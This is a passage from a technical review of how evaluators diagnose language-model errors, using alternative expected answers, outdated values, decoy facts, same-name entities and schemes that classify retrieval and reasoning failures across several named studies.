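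An evaluator can investigate further by asking a separate question about what the passage states. A model that replies "Taiwan" can evidently read the edited passage, although it may still have ignored it when it answered the original question. The evaluator can also vary whether the document should be trusted. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) uses genuine documents that later went out of date, and compares how often a model gives the old answer for dates when the document was valid and for dates when it was not. A model that reads the document and takes account of its date should give the old answer much more often for the valid dates. A model that ignored the document but already knew the history would do the same, so the evaluator also needs to know how the model answers without the document.

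### Changing the rule instead of the fact

Evaluators can mostly avoid the question of whether the model should trust the supplied text by changing a rule instead of a fact, because an instruction to add in base 9 cannot be true or false. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) called such exercises counterfactual tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. These tasks require familiar reasoning under unfamiliar conditions, and the alternative expected answer is the one that would be correct under the usual conditions.

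In base 9, each column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 25 and 37, a model adds 5 and 7 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over. It writes 3, carries 1, and adds 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 in the next column, so the reference answer is 63. A model that carried at ten, as in base 10, would answer 62.

Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4, an older model, 1,000 two-digit sums in base 10 and 1,000 in base 9. Without instructions to reason step by step, it got all of the base-10 sums right but only 23% of the base-9 sums. With those instructions, it scored 98% in base 10 and 39% in base 9. It seemed to understand base 9, since it could name the next number in a sequence 90% of the time. Giving it 16 worked examples raised its base-9 score to 88%.

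These figures are consistent with a model that slipped back into base 10, but a model that worked in base 9 throughout and made mistakes could have had the same score. The researchers chose sums with different answers in the two bases, so they could have counted how many wrong answers matched the base-10 answer. However, they reported only accuracies.

Even a count of matches could mislead, because the answers 62 and 63 differ by only one. A model that used base 9 but miscounted by one in the units column could also match the base-10 answer. Sums that carry in both columns avoid this. For example, 58 + 67 is 136 in base 9 and 125 in base 10, and a single error of one doesn't turn the first answer into the second.

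Accuracy can sometimes be evidence against a suspected cause, as in the study's chess task. The researchers swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked whether a four-move opening was legal. Every opening was legal on one of the two boards and illegal on the other, so any wrong answer about the swapped board matched the right answer for the standard one, and the match doesn't show why the model was wrong. But a model that always used the standard board would get nearly everything wrong. GPT-4 judged 88% of openings correctly on the standard board when it reasoned step by step, so it would have scored about 12% on the swapped board if it had treated both the same way. It scored 54%. It may have been guessing, or using the right board some of the time, but it was not consistently using the standard board.

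On another task, GPT-4 had to place three objects in a room after the researchers had reversed all four compass directions. It scored 9%, below the 17% expected from random placement, which suggests a systematic mistake. The obvious explanation is that GPT-4 used the normal directions, but again the researchers did not report whether its wrong answers matched the placements those directions would give.

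*KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) includes 250 multiple-choice questions about fictional worlds from films, television and games, in which the correct answer differs from the one that would be true in real life. The researchers measured how often each model chose the real-life answer and found that this share generally rose as accuracy fell. They attributed this to the models' fixed knowledge.

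However, their real-life answer ratio is a share of all answers, including the correct ones. A model that makes more mistakes will usually make more of every kind of mistake, so the ratio can rise even if stored knowledge causes the same proportion of errors. Dividing it by the error rate gives a different picture:

| Model | Correct | Real-life answers, share of all answers | Real-life answers, share of errors |
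|---|---|---|---|
| O1-preview | 92.8% | 5.2% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 4.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2-1.5B (without chat training) | 35.6% | 36.8% | 57% |
| MAP-Neo-7B (with chat training) | 38.4% | 9.2% | 15% |

O1-preview gave far fewer real-life answers than Qwen2-1.5B, but they made up a larger proportion of its errors. It made only 18 errors, 13 of them real-life answers, so the difference in proportion may be due to chance. MAP-Neo-7B was about as inaccurate as Qwen2-1.5B, but few of its errors were real-life answers. Its other wrong answers presumably had different causes, and some may have been in a format that the grading software could not read.

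Even the corrected share includes some errors that stored knowledge did not cause, because some guesses will also match the real-life answer. Asking the models about the same fictional worlds without the real-life option would give some idea of how many errors they make for other reasons.

### Answers that used to be correct

Stored knowledge can also produce a wrong answer when a fact has changed. The evaluator can then use the earlier value as the alternative expected answer instead of inventing one. *norregel* (Nicolaysen, 2026) tests this with 880 questions about amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law. The model must give the value on a given date without being supplied any documents. The grading software compares each response with the rule's recorded history and classes the answer as correct, outdated, wrong or impossible to interpret.

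Claude Opus 5.5, a current model, got 46.7% of the questions right and gave an outdated value for 6.5%. Outdated values were about one in eight of its failures, so for these questions at least, outdated knowledge explains few of the errors. The model gave another 408 wrong values, of which 359 appeared nowhere in the recorded history of the rule and the rest came into force after the date in the question. The 359 may include some genuine old values, because the records do not always go back to the beginning. Some of the apparently correct answers may also be outdated ones, because in 234 of the 880 questions the correct value was the same as an earlier one and the software could not tell them apart.

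In a second test, with eight models, Nicolaysen found that outdated answers were 17.8 percentage points more common for values that took effect after a model's training data ended (95% interval 7.7 to 28.9). This analysis counted a match with any earlier value, and some rules had more earlier values than others. When only the most recent different value counted, so that each question had a single alternative, the difference fell to 3.9 points (95% interval −3.6 to 12.7). Nicolaysen had announced both analyses in advance and concluded that the original result was not robust. Much of the apparent effect may have come from giving some questions more chances to match.

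An outdated answer can arise in two ways, and *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates them using dated records of who held various offices. Suppose a model's training data ends in 2024. If it names someone who left office in 2025, it could not have learned about the successor from that data. If it names someone who left in 2020, the data could have included the successor, and the paper calls the mistake an anachronism. New training data or a search tool might fix the first mistake. In the second case, the model may have failed to select the right name from memory, or it may never have learned the successor's name. Asking the model who held the office in several years would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that correctly names the successor for 2022 has evidently learned the name. Evaluators can also put the old and new values in the same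 prompt to ensure that the model has access to both.

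## Experiments with several competing values in one prompt

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested models with prompts that list updates to several variables in mixed order and then ask for the latest value of each. In their short example, "visual art" changes from Braque to Pollock to Basquiat to seascape, with updates to "tools" and "landform" in between. "Seascape" is the reference answer, and the three earlier values are alternative expected answers. A program can compare each wrong answer with every value in the prompt.

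The full test had up to 46 variables, each with up to 400 values. With few updates, most wrong answers were values from just before the latest one. With more updates, the wrong answers came from much earlier in the list, and at the highest update counts the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared in the list.

Old values can't fully explain these errors. In another version of the test, Wang and Sun changed only how many of the 46 variables the model had to report. Each variable still had the same number of updates, and so the same number of old values. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly always right when it had to report two variables, but was right less than 5% of the time when it had to report all 46.

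### Asking for the first value or the latest

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, extended the test by asking two questions about the same list, one for the first value in a category and one for the latest. Their lists had 46 categories, such as musical instruments and programming languages, with three to 300 values in each. Across the 39 models with complete results, average accuracy was about 94% on both questions when each category had three values. With 300 values, it fell to 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest.

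A program then compared each wrong answer with the whole list. This part of the analysis covered 54 models:

| What the model gave | First-value question (5,409 errors) | Latest-value question (9,753 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| No value | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value from the right category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value from a different category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A value that was not in the list | 0.9% | 0.2% |
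| Nearly the right value | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The errors in the first row are cases where the model gave no value. Chattaraj and Raj call them "retrieval failures", but there was no search component that could have failed.

The errors in the second row are far too common to be random picks from the prompt. With 46 categories of equal size, a random pick would come from the right category about 2% of the time, but when a wrong answer was a value from the list, it came from the right category about 99% of the time on both questions.

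The models almost certainly took their wrong answers from the list, since fewer than 1% of errors were invented values. A model could also get the category right without using the list, for example by naming any musical instrument, but it would then often name a value that wasn't in the prompt. The researchers drew the values from pools of 478 to 624 per category, so even the longest prompts left out at least a third of each pool, and a guess could also fall outside the pool.

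That explains only about half of the errors. In most of the others, the model gave no value, so there was nothing to compare with the alternative answers. The model may have stopped partway through, stopped following the format or declined to answer. Chattaraj and Raj found an explicit refusal in 8.6% of the missing answers to the latest-value question and in none of those to the first-value question, so nearly all of them remain unexplained. The true share of missing answers may be higher, because they dropped any session in which their software could extract answers for fewer than half of the categories.

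### What the errors say about the mechanism

Chattaraj and Raj argue that models get the two questions wrong in different ways. They say a model gradually loses track of the first value as updates accumulate, but misses the latest value because it is still drawn to earlier ones. The table gives this only limited support, since the two columns differ by about 10 percentage points and the two main kinds of error are common in each.

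Chattaraj and Raj also looked at where in the list the wrong values came from. With three values per category, the wrong answers to the first-value question had an average position of 0.72, on a scale that appears to run from 0 for the first value to 1 for the last. The only wrong values available were the second and third, at 0.5 and 1, so random choice between them would give an average of 0.75. The result therefore doesn't support the pull towards late values that Chattaraj and Raj infer from it. On the latest-value question, the average was 0.12, and random choice would give 0.25. This suggests a pull towards the first value, but it faded with more updates, as both averages moved towards the middle, where random choice would also put them.

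The errors on the latest-value question were not independent either. With 200 or more values per category, a model's accuracy in a single session tended to be above 85% or below 5%. Wrong answers therefore came in batches, and one misunderstanding of the question could account for a whole batch. This makes the 9,753 errors much weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be.

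Chattaraj and Raj attribute the pull towards early values to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the prompt influences the next word. They inferred this from the pattern of answers and did not measure attention. In their limitations section, they acknowledge that they arrived at the explanation after seeing the results and that a single process could also produce those results.

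### Do old values cause the errors?

A prompt with many updates is also long, so a model might fail because of the length. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of length and number of updates in *When Context Changes* by giving one variable several successive values and using unrelated lines to control the length of the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was nearly always right when the variable had no old values. Its accuracy was 91% with two old values in a 20-line prompt and 38% with eight old values in an 80-line prompt.

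Of the model's 333 failures, 331 gave an old value of the right variable, and the other two copied a different value from the prompt. When there were four old values, the model gave the most recent one in 92 of 113 old-value errors, where random choice would give about 28, and it never gave the first. This bias towards recent values is the opposite of the bias towards early values that Chattaraj and Raj describe, although it resembles what Wang and Sun saw with few updates. An evaluator who knows that a model tends to give old values therefore still can't tell which old value to expect.

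A harder test from the same study gives better evidence about the cause. In long records of room bookings, delivery routes and similar matters, an entry had 256 old identifiers before its current one. GPT-4o, which could reason briefly before answering, gave the current identifier in four of 36 cases and an old one in the other 32. The researchers then assigned the old identifiers to a different record, so they were still in the prompt but were no longer old values of the same entry. GPT-4o got all 36 right. It also got all 36 right when neutral text replaced the old identifiers.

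Removing the suspected cause is a way to measure the false match rate, and these controls are a version of that method. Here, removing the cause eliminated the failures, which is stronger evidence than a drop in matches. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 questions correctly even with the 256 old identifiers in place, so repeated updates of this kind are not necessarily difficult for a strong reasoning model.

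The wording of the prompt can also create apparent errors. In another set of dialogues, a user stated a preference, changed it, and later mentioned the old one with the words "I am still thinking about". Qwen2.5-7B gave the old preference 84.8% of the time, but a person might reasonably take that remark to mean the user had changed their mind again. When the researchers reworded the remark to say that the old choice was no longer current, the rate fell to 25.5%, so most of the apparent errors depended on the ambiguous wording.

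Some of the effect remained when the wording was clear. Guo and colleagues tested a remark that explicitly described the old preference as outdated. When they moved it from 20 or more messages before the question to between two and eight messages before it, and kept the messages otherwise the same, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of old answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no old answers in either version.

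The figure of 331 out of 333 is also specific to prompts built around updates. Guo and colleagues applied a similar comparison to two existing benchmarks, Entity Tracking and BABILong, in which the state of an object or person changes during a text. Earlier states of the right item accounted for 25.9% of the errors on Entity Tracking and only 1.4% on BABILong (about nine of roughly 650). A model that fails on a text with changing facts has therefore often made some mistake other than giving an earlier state.

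### How the answer format changes the matches

The same model can make different kinds of error depending on the answer format. Guo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 783 questions about changing preferences from another benchmark, ICF-Bench, once with free-form answers and once as multiple choice. Its accuracy was almost the same (69.3% and 70.9%), but it gave an old preference in 82.1% of its free-form errors, compared with 29.4% of its multiple-choice errors.

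The free-form figure relies partly on a model judge. Software could classify only the clear answers, so GPT-4o labelled the other 577 as current, old or something else. In a check of 40 answers, the combined labels agreed with human ones on 36, and all four disagreements were about whether an answer was correct or "other". At that rate, about 58 of the judge's labels would be wrong. Even if all 58 were failures marked as correct, old preferences would still make up about two-thirds of the failures. The difference between the formats is therefore probably real, although a check that included only 13 failures can't establish the judge's error rate very precisely.

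Guo and colleagues conclude that multiple choice hides the use of old values rather than preventing it. The similar accuracy fits this but doesn't prove it, because the model may have failed on different questions in each format. It may also have guessed more when it could see the options. With three wrong options, for example, a third of the errors would be old preferences from guessing alone, which is close to the observed share.

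An evaluator who measures match sensitivity with free-form questions can't safely use the result to interpret multiple-choice errors. If fewer of the errors are old values, the cause may also be a change of format rather than a real improvement.

### When the current value has to be worked out

In all of these tests, the prompt states the current value somewhere. Guo and colleagues also wrote logs that don't state it. A warehouse or software-release log begins with a list of items in 16 numbered slots, followed by 2,048 operations. Only operations marked as completed production operations take effect, and each of these moves the contents of two, three or four slots in a cycle. The model has to say which item is in a particular slot at the end.

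GPT-5.6 Sol answered nine of the 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. In nine of its 22 failures, Opus reached the output limit without answering, and in the other 13 it named an item that had been in the slot earlier. When the researchers supplied the final contents of the slots, both models answered all 40 questions correctly, so they could evidently read those contents. But this version was much shorter and required no tracking, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the longer task went wrong.

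The log has no line showing what is in the slot at the end, so the model has to derive this from hundreds of steps. Unlike in the simpler tests, then, answering with an old item isn't necessarily a selection failure. The model may have overlooked a relevant line, which is closer to a selection failure, or used the right line and worked out the wrong result, which is a reasoning failure.

Opus's written reasoning shows the second kind of mistake in one of the software-release logs. Opus worked backwards from the end and correctly followed the item through its 210 most recent moves. It then found the right line, operation 514, but misapplied it. The operation had moved the item from slot 14 to slot 8, but Opus wrote that the item came from slot 8. From then on, it followed a different item, which it eventually gave as the answer.

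The item it named had been in the slot until operation 2,044, so a program that looked only at the answer would label it as an old value. That label is almost uninformative here because nearly any wrong answer would probably get it. In this log, the correct item moved about once every seven operations. If the contents of the queried slot changed at a similar rate, the slot had well over 200 occupants drawn from only 16 items, so nearly every wrong item would have been there at some point. The false match rate is therefore close to 100%, and Opus's 13 matches would be unsurprising whatever the cause.

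Another failure by Opus received the same label for a different reason. In a second set of logs, some operations took effect only when a later line confirmed them. Opus stated that no later operation had touched the slot, but one confirmed at line 1,007 had put a different item there. This is closer to a selection failure, because the model had the necessary line and did not use it. Opus got 12 of 17 questions right on these logs and 16 of 17 when the log recorded each effect where it happened. The difference suggests that the delayed confirmations caused some of the errors, but with so few logs it could be due to chance.

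A booking task in the same study produced an even clearer false match. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a plan that would have been best under an earlier set of requirements. The prompt for that question contained only the current requirements, so the match was not evidence that the model had used outdated information.

### Decoy facts in a long text

Researchers can also place several similar facts in a text and ask for one of them, instead of updating a value. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, hid a target fact among sentences from a novel, along with several decoys that gave other values in the same style. GPT-4o found the right value in all 10 trials with 100 sentences. With 300, 500 and 1,000 sentences, it was right in eight of 10 trials at each length.

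The researchers read all of the wrong answers and found that every one was a decoy. But the 40 trials produced only six errors. Even if 39% of the model's errors on this task were not decoys, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing six decoys out of six. The 95% upper bound on the share of other errors is therefore about 39%, which makes this much weaker evidence than 331 out of 333.

Ghaffari and colleagues propose that more decoys can attract the model's attention in a longer text. They caution that their experiment "does not establish attention interference as the unique underlying mechanism", because they did not observe attention in GPT-4o. The accuracy figures also give the theory little support, since accuracy did not fall between 300 and 1,000 sentences, and a drop from 10 correct answers to eight could easily be chance.

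A second experiment kept the number of records at 300 and varied the kind of distractor. One question asked for the name of Stannis Baratheon's castle (Dragonstone). In one version, the other records used exactly the same sentence pattern for characters with different names. In another, they described the castles of characters who shared his surname, such as Robert and Renly Baratheon. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 88.9% with different names and 100% with the shared surname, so the more similar names did not cause more errors. However, about a third of the calls to Claude failed for technical reasons, leaving only 36 answers with different names and 32 with the shared surname.

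The models also had to cite the record they had used. Claude's citations were correct exactly as often as its answers, which suggests that its errors came from choosing the wrong record. GPT-4.1 always cited the right record but answered incorrectly twice in the version with different names and once in the version with a shared surname. Those three errors don't look like failures to find the record, but the citations can't rule that out, because a model can cite one record and take its answer from another.

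Decoys should leave one answer clearly right. In a further test with a small open model, Ghaffari and colleagues asked for a secret code and added decoys that differed from the true sentence only in the number. Accuracy was 67% with one decoy, 33% with two and 7% with five. They interpret this as evidence that a few confusable decoys cause most of the drop in accuracy. But nothing in the wording seems to identify the true code, and a model that picked one at random would score 50%, 33% and 17%. With 15 trials per condition, the observed figures are roughly what guessing would produce. The model sometimes listed several candidate codes, which seems sensible when the question has no clear answer.

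Changing the number of items in a prompt can accidentally change something else, such as their positions. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book on testing and running language models, Verma (2026) planted either four or eight facts in a long text and asked a model for all of them. The model found every fact in 25% of the trials with four facts and 85% of the trials with eight. More facts should not make the task easier, and Verma found that the software had placed more of them near the end of the text in the eight-fact version. Verma discarded the results because the effect of number could not be separated from the effect of position. In a corrected test with four facts in fixed positions, Qwen3-8B found all of them in all 30 trials at every length, up to about 28,000 tokens.

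This mistake was noticeable because it produced an implausible result. If the software had instead moved the facts to harder positions as their number grew, accuracy would have fallen, and the drop might have been mistaken for the expected effect of competition. A test with competing values should therefore keep the right answer in the same position, or at least vary its position in the same way in every condition.

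### Documents about people with the same name

People and things that share a name provide competing values that nobody has to invent. For example, a musician called Abe Lincoln played the trombone, and a search for his instrument may return documents about the president. In *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021) collected thousands of sets of people and things that share a name, called AmbER sets. They used these sets to test search components, not the models that write answers.

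For questions about people, Chen and colleagues counted how often a search system ranked a document about someone else with the same name above the right one. A keyword search made this mistake for 28% of questions about the best-known person with a name and 76% of questions about the others. Three systems more sophisticated than keyword search made it for 3% to 4% of questions about the best-known person and 27% to 29% of questions about the others. Chen and colleagues point out that a correct result for the best-known person alone would prove little, because a system that always favoured that person would also get it right.

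If only the top document reaches the model, these mistakes become retrieval failures, but the model's answer may not reveal them. To make each question point to one person, the researchers used only facts that were recorded for no one else in the set. The president has no recorded instrument, so his document supplies no alternative answer to the question about the trombonist. "Where was Abe Lincoln born?" would have a different answer for each man, but it doesn't specify which one the user means. If an evaluator instead asks where the musician Abe Lincoln was born, the question has one right answer, and the president's birthplace is the alternative answer expected if the model uses the wrong document.

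In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) deliberately kept the questions ambiguous and gave the model the documents directly. One question asks where Judge Day was born, and the documents describe three judges with that name, from Alabama, Ohio and Rhode Island. The reference answer must give all three places and say which judge was born in each. The researchers sort other responses into four groups. A partial answer identifies some of the judges and their birthplaces. An ambiguous answer gives one place without saying which judge was born there. A merged answer gives several places without properly separating the judges. The fourth group contains responses that give no answer.

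These groups describe what is missing from an answer, not why it is missing. A model that replies "Alabama" may have missed the other judges, or it may have identified all three and interpreted the question as being about one of them. A merged answer matches more than one alternative, so a program that stopped at the first match would not detect the confusion between the judges. Even with all the documents supplied, GPT-4 gave complete answers to only 58% of questions when given worked examples, about 20 percentage points more than without them.

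Under the comparison rule, the software checks whether each judge's name and birthplace appear somewhere in the answer, but not whether they are matched correctly. An answer that swapped two of the birthplaces would still count as complete. Lee and colleagues found no such swaps when they read 600 answers, so this probably had little effect on their results. A test for use of the wrong document would need to check each pair, because a swapped birthplace is the error it must detect.

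## Sorting failures by the evidence and the trace

Planting false facts or decoys works only when the evaluator writes the prompt. People who run a system usually start with wrong answers to questions they did not design. The most common way to sort these is to check whether the system retrieved the evidence needed for the right answer. The failure counts as "retrieval" if it did not and "reasoning" if it did.

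Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA*. A user asks which social media platform brought the most new followers in the past month, and the system has to search the user's old conversations. The first search finds that the user gained 120 followers on Twitter and that Facebook was steady at about 800. Only the third round of searching finds the gain of about 200 followers on TikTok, and the system correctly answers TikTok.

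Suppose the system had stopped after the first round and answered "Twitter". Its reasoning would have been sound, and "retrieval" would be a fair label. If it had answered "Facebook", the rule would give the same label, even though the retrieved evidence pointed to Twitter. The system would probably have compared total followers instead of new ones, and it might well have made the same mistake even if it had retrieved the TikTok record. Listing "Twitter" and "Facebook" as alternative expected answers would separate these two cases, which the evidence check alone can't do.

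The "reasoning" label is just as broad. It covers cases where the model picked an outdated value or relied on stored knowledge, and even cases where the grader marked a right answer wrong. Researchers have therefore developed more detailed schemes.

### Sixteen error types

Leung and colleagues divide the errors of document-based systems into 16 types, grouped by the stage that caused them. They also built a program called RAGEC, which assigns each failure to a stage and then to a type. These are its results for 832 wrong answers to English questions about finance, law and medicine:

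| Stage | Error types | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting documents into passages | Passages too small; passages too large; text separated from its context | 239 |
| Retrieval | Needed passages missed; passages only loosely related; passages that share keywords with the question but not its meaning | 262 |
| Reranking | Needed passages ranked too low; irrelevant passages ranked too high | 59 |
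| Generation | Answering instead of abstaining; invented content; over-reliance on stored knowledge; incomplete answer; misinterpretation; answering a different question; wrong order of events; numerical error | 272 |

RAGEC works backwards from the answer. GPT-4o first checks whether the answer is wrong by comparing it with the reference. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then picks out the passages needed for the right answer. RAGEC runs this step ten times and keeps the passages picked more than eight times.

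If more than half of the needed passages reached the model that writes the answer, RAGEC assigns the failure to generation. Otherwise, if the reranking step dropped a needed passage that the search had found, RAGEC assigns the failure to reranking. If neither applies, GPT-4o-mini lists the concepts in the question and checks how many appear in the needed passages. If fewer than 80% do, RAGEC attributes the failure to how the documents were split. It classifies all remaining failures as retrieval errors.

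This works for the earlier question about Price and Torres. The reranking step dropped one of the two needed passages, so only half of them reached the model, and RAGEC would assign the failure to reranking. If the question had covered three defendants and reranking had again dropped only Price's passage, two of the three needed passages would have reached the model. RAGEC would then assign the failure to generation, even though the model still had no way of knowing Price's sentence.

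Wrong answers to questions that the documents can't answer also count as generation errors, because there are no needed passages to find. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, the question was which stock exchange a company trades on, and the answer wasn't in the documents. The system answered "The New York Stock Exchange" after the reranking step had passed on irrelevant passages that mentioned New York. They present this as a reranking error. Under RAGEC's rules it should be a generation error, since the model ought to have said that it could not answer. Both labels are reasonable, because either a better reranker or a more cautious model might have prevented the mistake.

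Not all of the generation errors are reasoning failures either. "Misinterpretation" accounts for 178 of the 272, and it covers any misuse of the retrieved text. In one example, the model had to give the sentences that two defendants received. It gave one correctly, but for the other it reported only a right to appeal within 30 days. That looks more like a failure to select the right information than a faulty inference.

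To test RAGEC, Leung and colleagues labelled 377 failures by hand, choosing the earliest stage that went wrong. RAGEC's labels matched theirs on the stage for 57.8% of the failures and on the error type for 40.3%. Random labels in the same proportions would have matched on the stage about 28% of the time. On the simpler question of whether the failure arose before or during generation, RAGEC's labels matched 76% of the time, compared with about 59% by chance.

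The disagreements also lean towards generation. RAGEC assigned 122 of the 377 failures to that stage, but the researchers traced 60 of those to an earlier one. An engineer who trusted the program would therefore spend too much effort on the model. Repeating the labelling does little to help, because GPT-4o-mini's labels agree with each other far more than with people's. When it chose an error type ten times for each of the 832 failures, at least eight of the choices agreed in 76% of cases.

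The order of the checks may explain part of this. The researchers looked for the earliest fault, while RAGEC starts at the end and stops at the first one it finds. But a version that worked forwards agreed with the researchers even less often (47.5% of stages) and did not correctly identify any errors in splitting the documents. That version also used a model to judge each stage instead of measuring which passages had got through, so the order was not the only difference. Leung and colleagues chose the final design because it agreed best with their labels, so 57.8% may be slightly optimistic for a new system.

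They then used RAGEC's results to change how their system split documents and to pass more passages to the model, and the number of wrong answers fell from 832 to 534. This is good evidence that at least some of the failures came from the stages before generation. Generation errors rose slightly, from 272 to 288. The model had not necessarily become worse, because RAGEC assigns any remaining failure to generation when the needed passages reach the model.

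### When bad reasoning causes a bad search

In a system that searches several times, the model's reasoning determines what it searches for. Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, give failures that start this way a label of their own. Their software divides a failed trace into numbered reasoning steps, searches, retrieved evidence and a final answer. A model judge then goes through the following checks in order:

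1. If the answer means the same as the reference but has a different form, it is a format error.
2. If the retrieved evidence was enough to reach the right answer, it is a reasoning error.
3. If the evidence was not enough, the judge examines the search queries. A valid query is specific, asks for something relevant and uses names from the question or from earlier evidence. If a valid query did not bring back the needed evidence, it is a retriever error.
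4. If every query rested on a mistake, such as an invented name or an unsupported assumption, it is a search error.

In one trace, the model had to say which of two places in the Chinese province of Liaoning is further south. It had retrieved passages that put Pulandian in the south of the province and Kaiyuan in the northeast, but it answered "Kaiyuan". Jiao and colleagues class this as a reasoning error.

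A search error is a reasoning failure that looks like a retrieval failure because the evidence is missing in both cases, so the simple rule would label both search errors and retriever errors "retrieval". In a set of 3,131 failed traces, a large model labelled 1,633 as retriever errors and 702 as search errors. If those labels are right, about 30% of the failures with missing evidence began with a mistake in the answering model's reasoning, and a better search engine would probably not help much with them.

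The rules are less clear when a trace contains more than one fault. Suppose a user asks where the director of a film was born. The model first searches for the birthplace of a particular person, without evidence that this person directed the film. It then searches properly for the director's name, but the search engine returns nothing useful. In the main paper, Jiao and colleagues state that the earliest error decides the label, which would make this a search error. In their appendix, they reserve the search error label for traces in which every query was faulty, which would make this a retriever error.

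The diagnosis can also omit an early mistake. If a later search had found the director's name and birthplace, the evidence would be sufficient, and a wrong answer would count as a reasoning error even if the model had spent most of its searches on the wrong person.

Jiao and colleagues trained smaller models to do the labelling, and these agreed with the large model 81.3% of the time. This figure measures how well the small models imitate the large one, not how often either identifies the real cause. Traces with known faults are a better test of that. Agreement was lowest for search errors (62%), and 364 of the 587 disagreements involved confusion between search errors and retriever errors.

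The researchers also tried to repair the 587 traces on which the models disagreed. The repair worked in 17.2% of cases with the small model's label and 19.8% with the large model's. This difference only weakly supports the large model's labels, though repairs for different types of error overlap, so a wrong label may not always do much harm.

### Why the shares differ between studies

Two studies of long-term memory used LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of questions about long conversation histories, but attributed very different shares of errors to retrieval. In *Chain-of-Memory*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) attributed 25.4% of 118 errors to retrieval and the rest to reasoning. Deng and colleagues attributed 3.2% of errors to retrieval on LongMemEval-S, but 27.2% on another benchmark, LoCoMo.

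The 3.2% is one error out of 31, so the true share could plausibly be as high as 17%. The systems also differ. Xu and colleagues' system retrieves 20 pieces of conversation and arranges them into chains, whereas Deng and colleagues' system can keep searching for up to ten rounds. It recovered 98.9% of the annotated evidence on LongMemEval-S and 80.5% on LoCoMo, where questions need more pieces of evidence. A system that nearly always finds the evidence will have few retrieval failures.

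The shares can vary just as much when the rule stays the same. RAGEC assigned 7% of failures to reranking on the English questions and 31% on Chinese questions from the same collection. On a set of Wikipedia questions whose documents were already divided into self-contained passages, it assigned no failures to splitting and 76% to generation.

The studies also use "reasoning" loosely. In about 12 of the 88 errors that Xu and colleagues classify as reasoning errors, the model used outdated information instead of the latest. These are better described as selection failures. About 26 of the 88 involved counting or combining items, such as counting things the user had only mentioned along with things the user had acquired. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they assigned the labels. Deng and colleagues combined automatic checks of the trace with judgments from a medium-sized model, and they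 warn that the resulting percentages are not exact causal rates.

Alternative expected answers could make some of these diagnoses more specific. Of the 27 reasoning errors that Deng and colleagues found on LongMemEval-S, 14 were on questions about time, and many of those came from miscalculating relative dates. Suppose a user writes on Monday 8 May, "I saw the dentist last Friday", and asks on Tuesday 20 June when the appointment was. The right answer is 5 May. An answer of 16 June would suggest that the model counted back from the date of the question instead of the date of the message.

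These shares don't measure how often missing evidence causes a failure, because they leave out the questions the system got right. On LoCoMo, Deng and colleagues' system stopped without all the annotated evidence on 27.2% of all questions, the same figure as retrieval's share of the errors. The match may be a coincidence, since the error analysis has a separate category for stopping too early and may come from a different run. But if evidence were missing as often for right answers as for wrong ones, there would be little reason to think its absence caused the wrong ones.

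### Right answers without the evidence

Ghawate (2026), in *FinRCA-Bench*, reports the right answers too. The benchmark consists of invented company accounts in which a transaction may not agree with the other records. The model has to choose from 15 possible causes or conclude that nothing is wrong. Ghawate planted the faults and therefore knew which records the model needed to see. There were 437 cases, including nine with technical failures that the table leaves out:

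| Retrieved records | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient | 95 | 254 | 27% |
| Sufficient | 15 | 64 | 19% |

Ghawate concludes that retrieval failures outnumber reasoning failures by 95 to 15. But far more cases had insufficient records (349) than sufficient ones (79), and the model failed in 19% of cases even when its records were sufficient. If the two groups were otherwise alike, that rate would produce about 66 failures among the 349 cases, so insufficient retrieval would account for only about 29 of the 95 failures attributed to it. This estimate relies on only 79 cases with sufficient records, so the true number could plausibly be anything from zero to about 63.

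The 254 right answers also undermine a common way of thinking about accuracy. Deng and colleagues use this approximation:

P(correct) ≈ P(evidence sufficient) × P(correct | evidence sufficient)

It assumes that a system never answers correctly without sufficient evidence. Under that assumption, accuracy on Ghawate's cases would be about 15%, but it was actually 73%.

The estimate of 29 is also questionable because the two groups differed in other ways. The model got every case wrong in three fault categories, which accounted for 69 of the 95 failures. In the first, a transaction appears in the bank's records but not in the company's, so the sign of the fault is a missing record, which a search can't return. In the second, the company has matched a payment to the wrong bank transaction. Ghawate had deliberately stopped the search from linking payments to bank transactions based only on similar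 amounts or dates. The third involves changes to a supplier's details, and the search had only limited access to supplier histories.

Outside these three categories, the model failed in 26 of the 280 cases with insufficient records (9%), compared with 19% of cases with sufficient records. Missing records may therefore explain nearly all of the failures in the three categories and few or none elsewhere, in which case 29 is much too low. But the model might have failed in those categories even with sufficient records. The data don't show which is true, because the model never had sufficient records when it made a diagnosis in those categories.

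As Ghawate acknowledges, the low failure rate in the other categories may mean that the standard of sufficiency was stricter than the task required. Only 80 of the 437 sets of records met the strictest test, which is close to the number in the "sufficient" row, while 159 contained every required record. A third of the cases in the full benchmark also contain no fault, so a model that reports no fault from an incomplete set of records may well be right about those cases.

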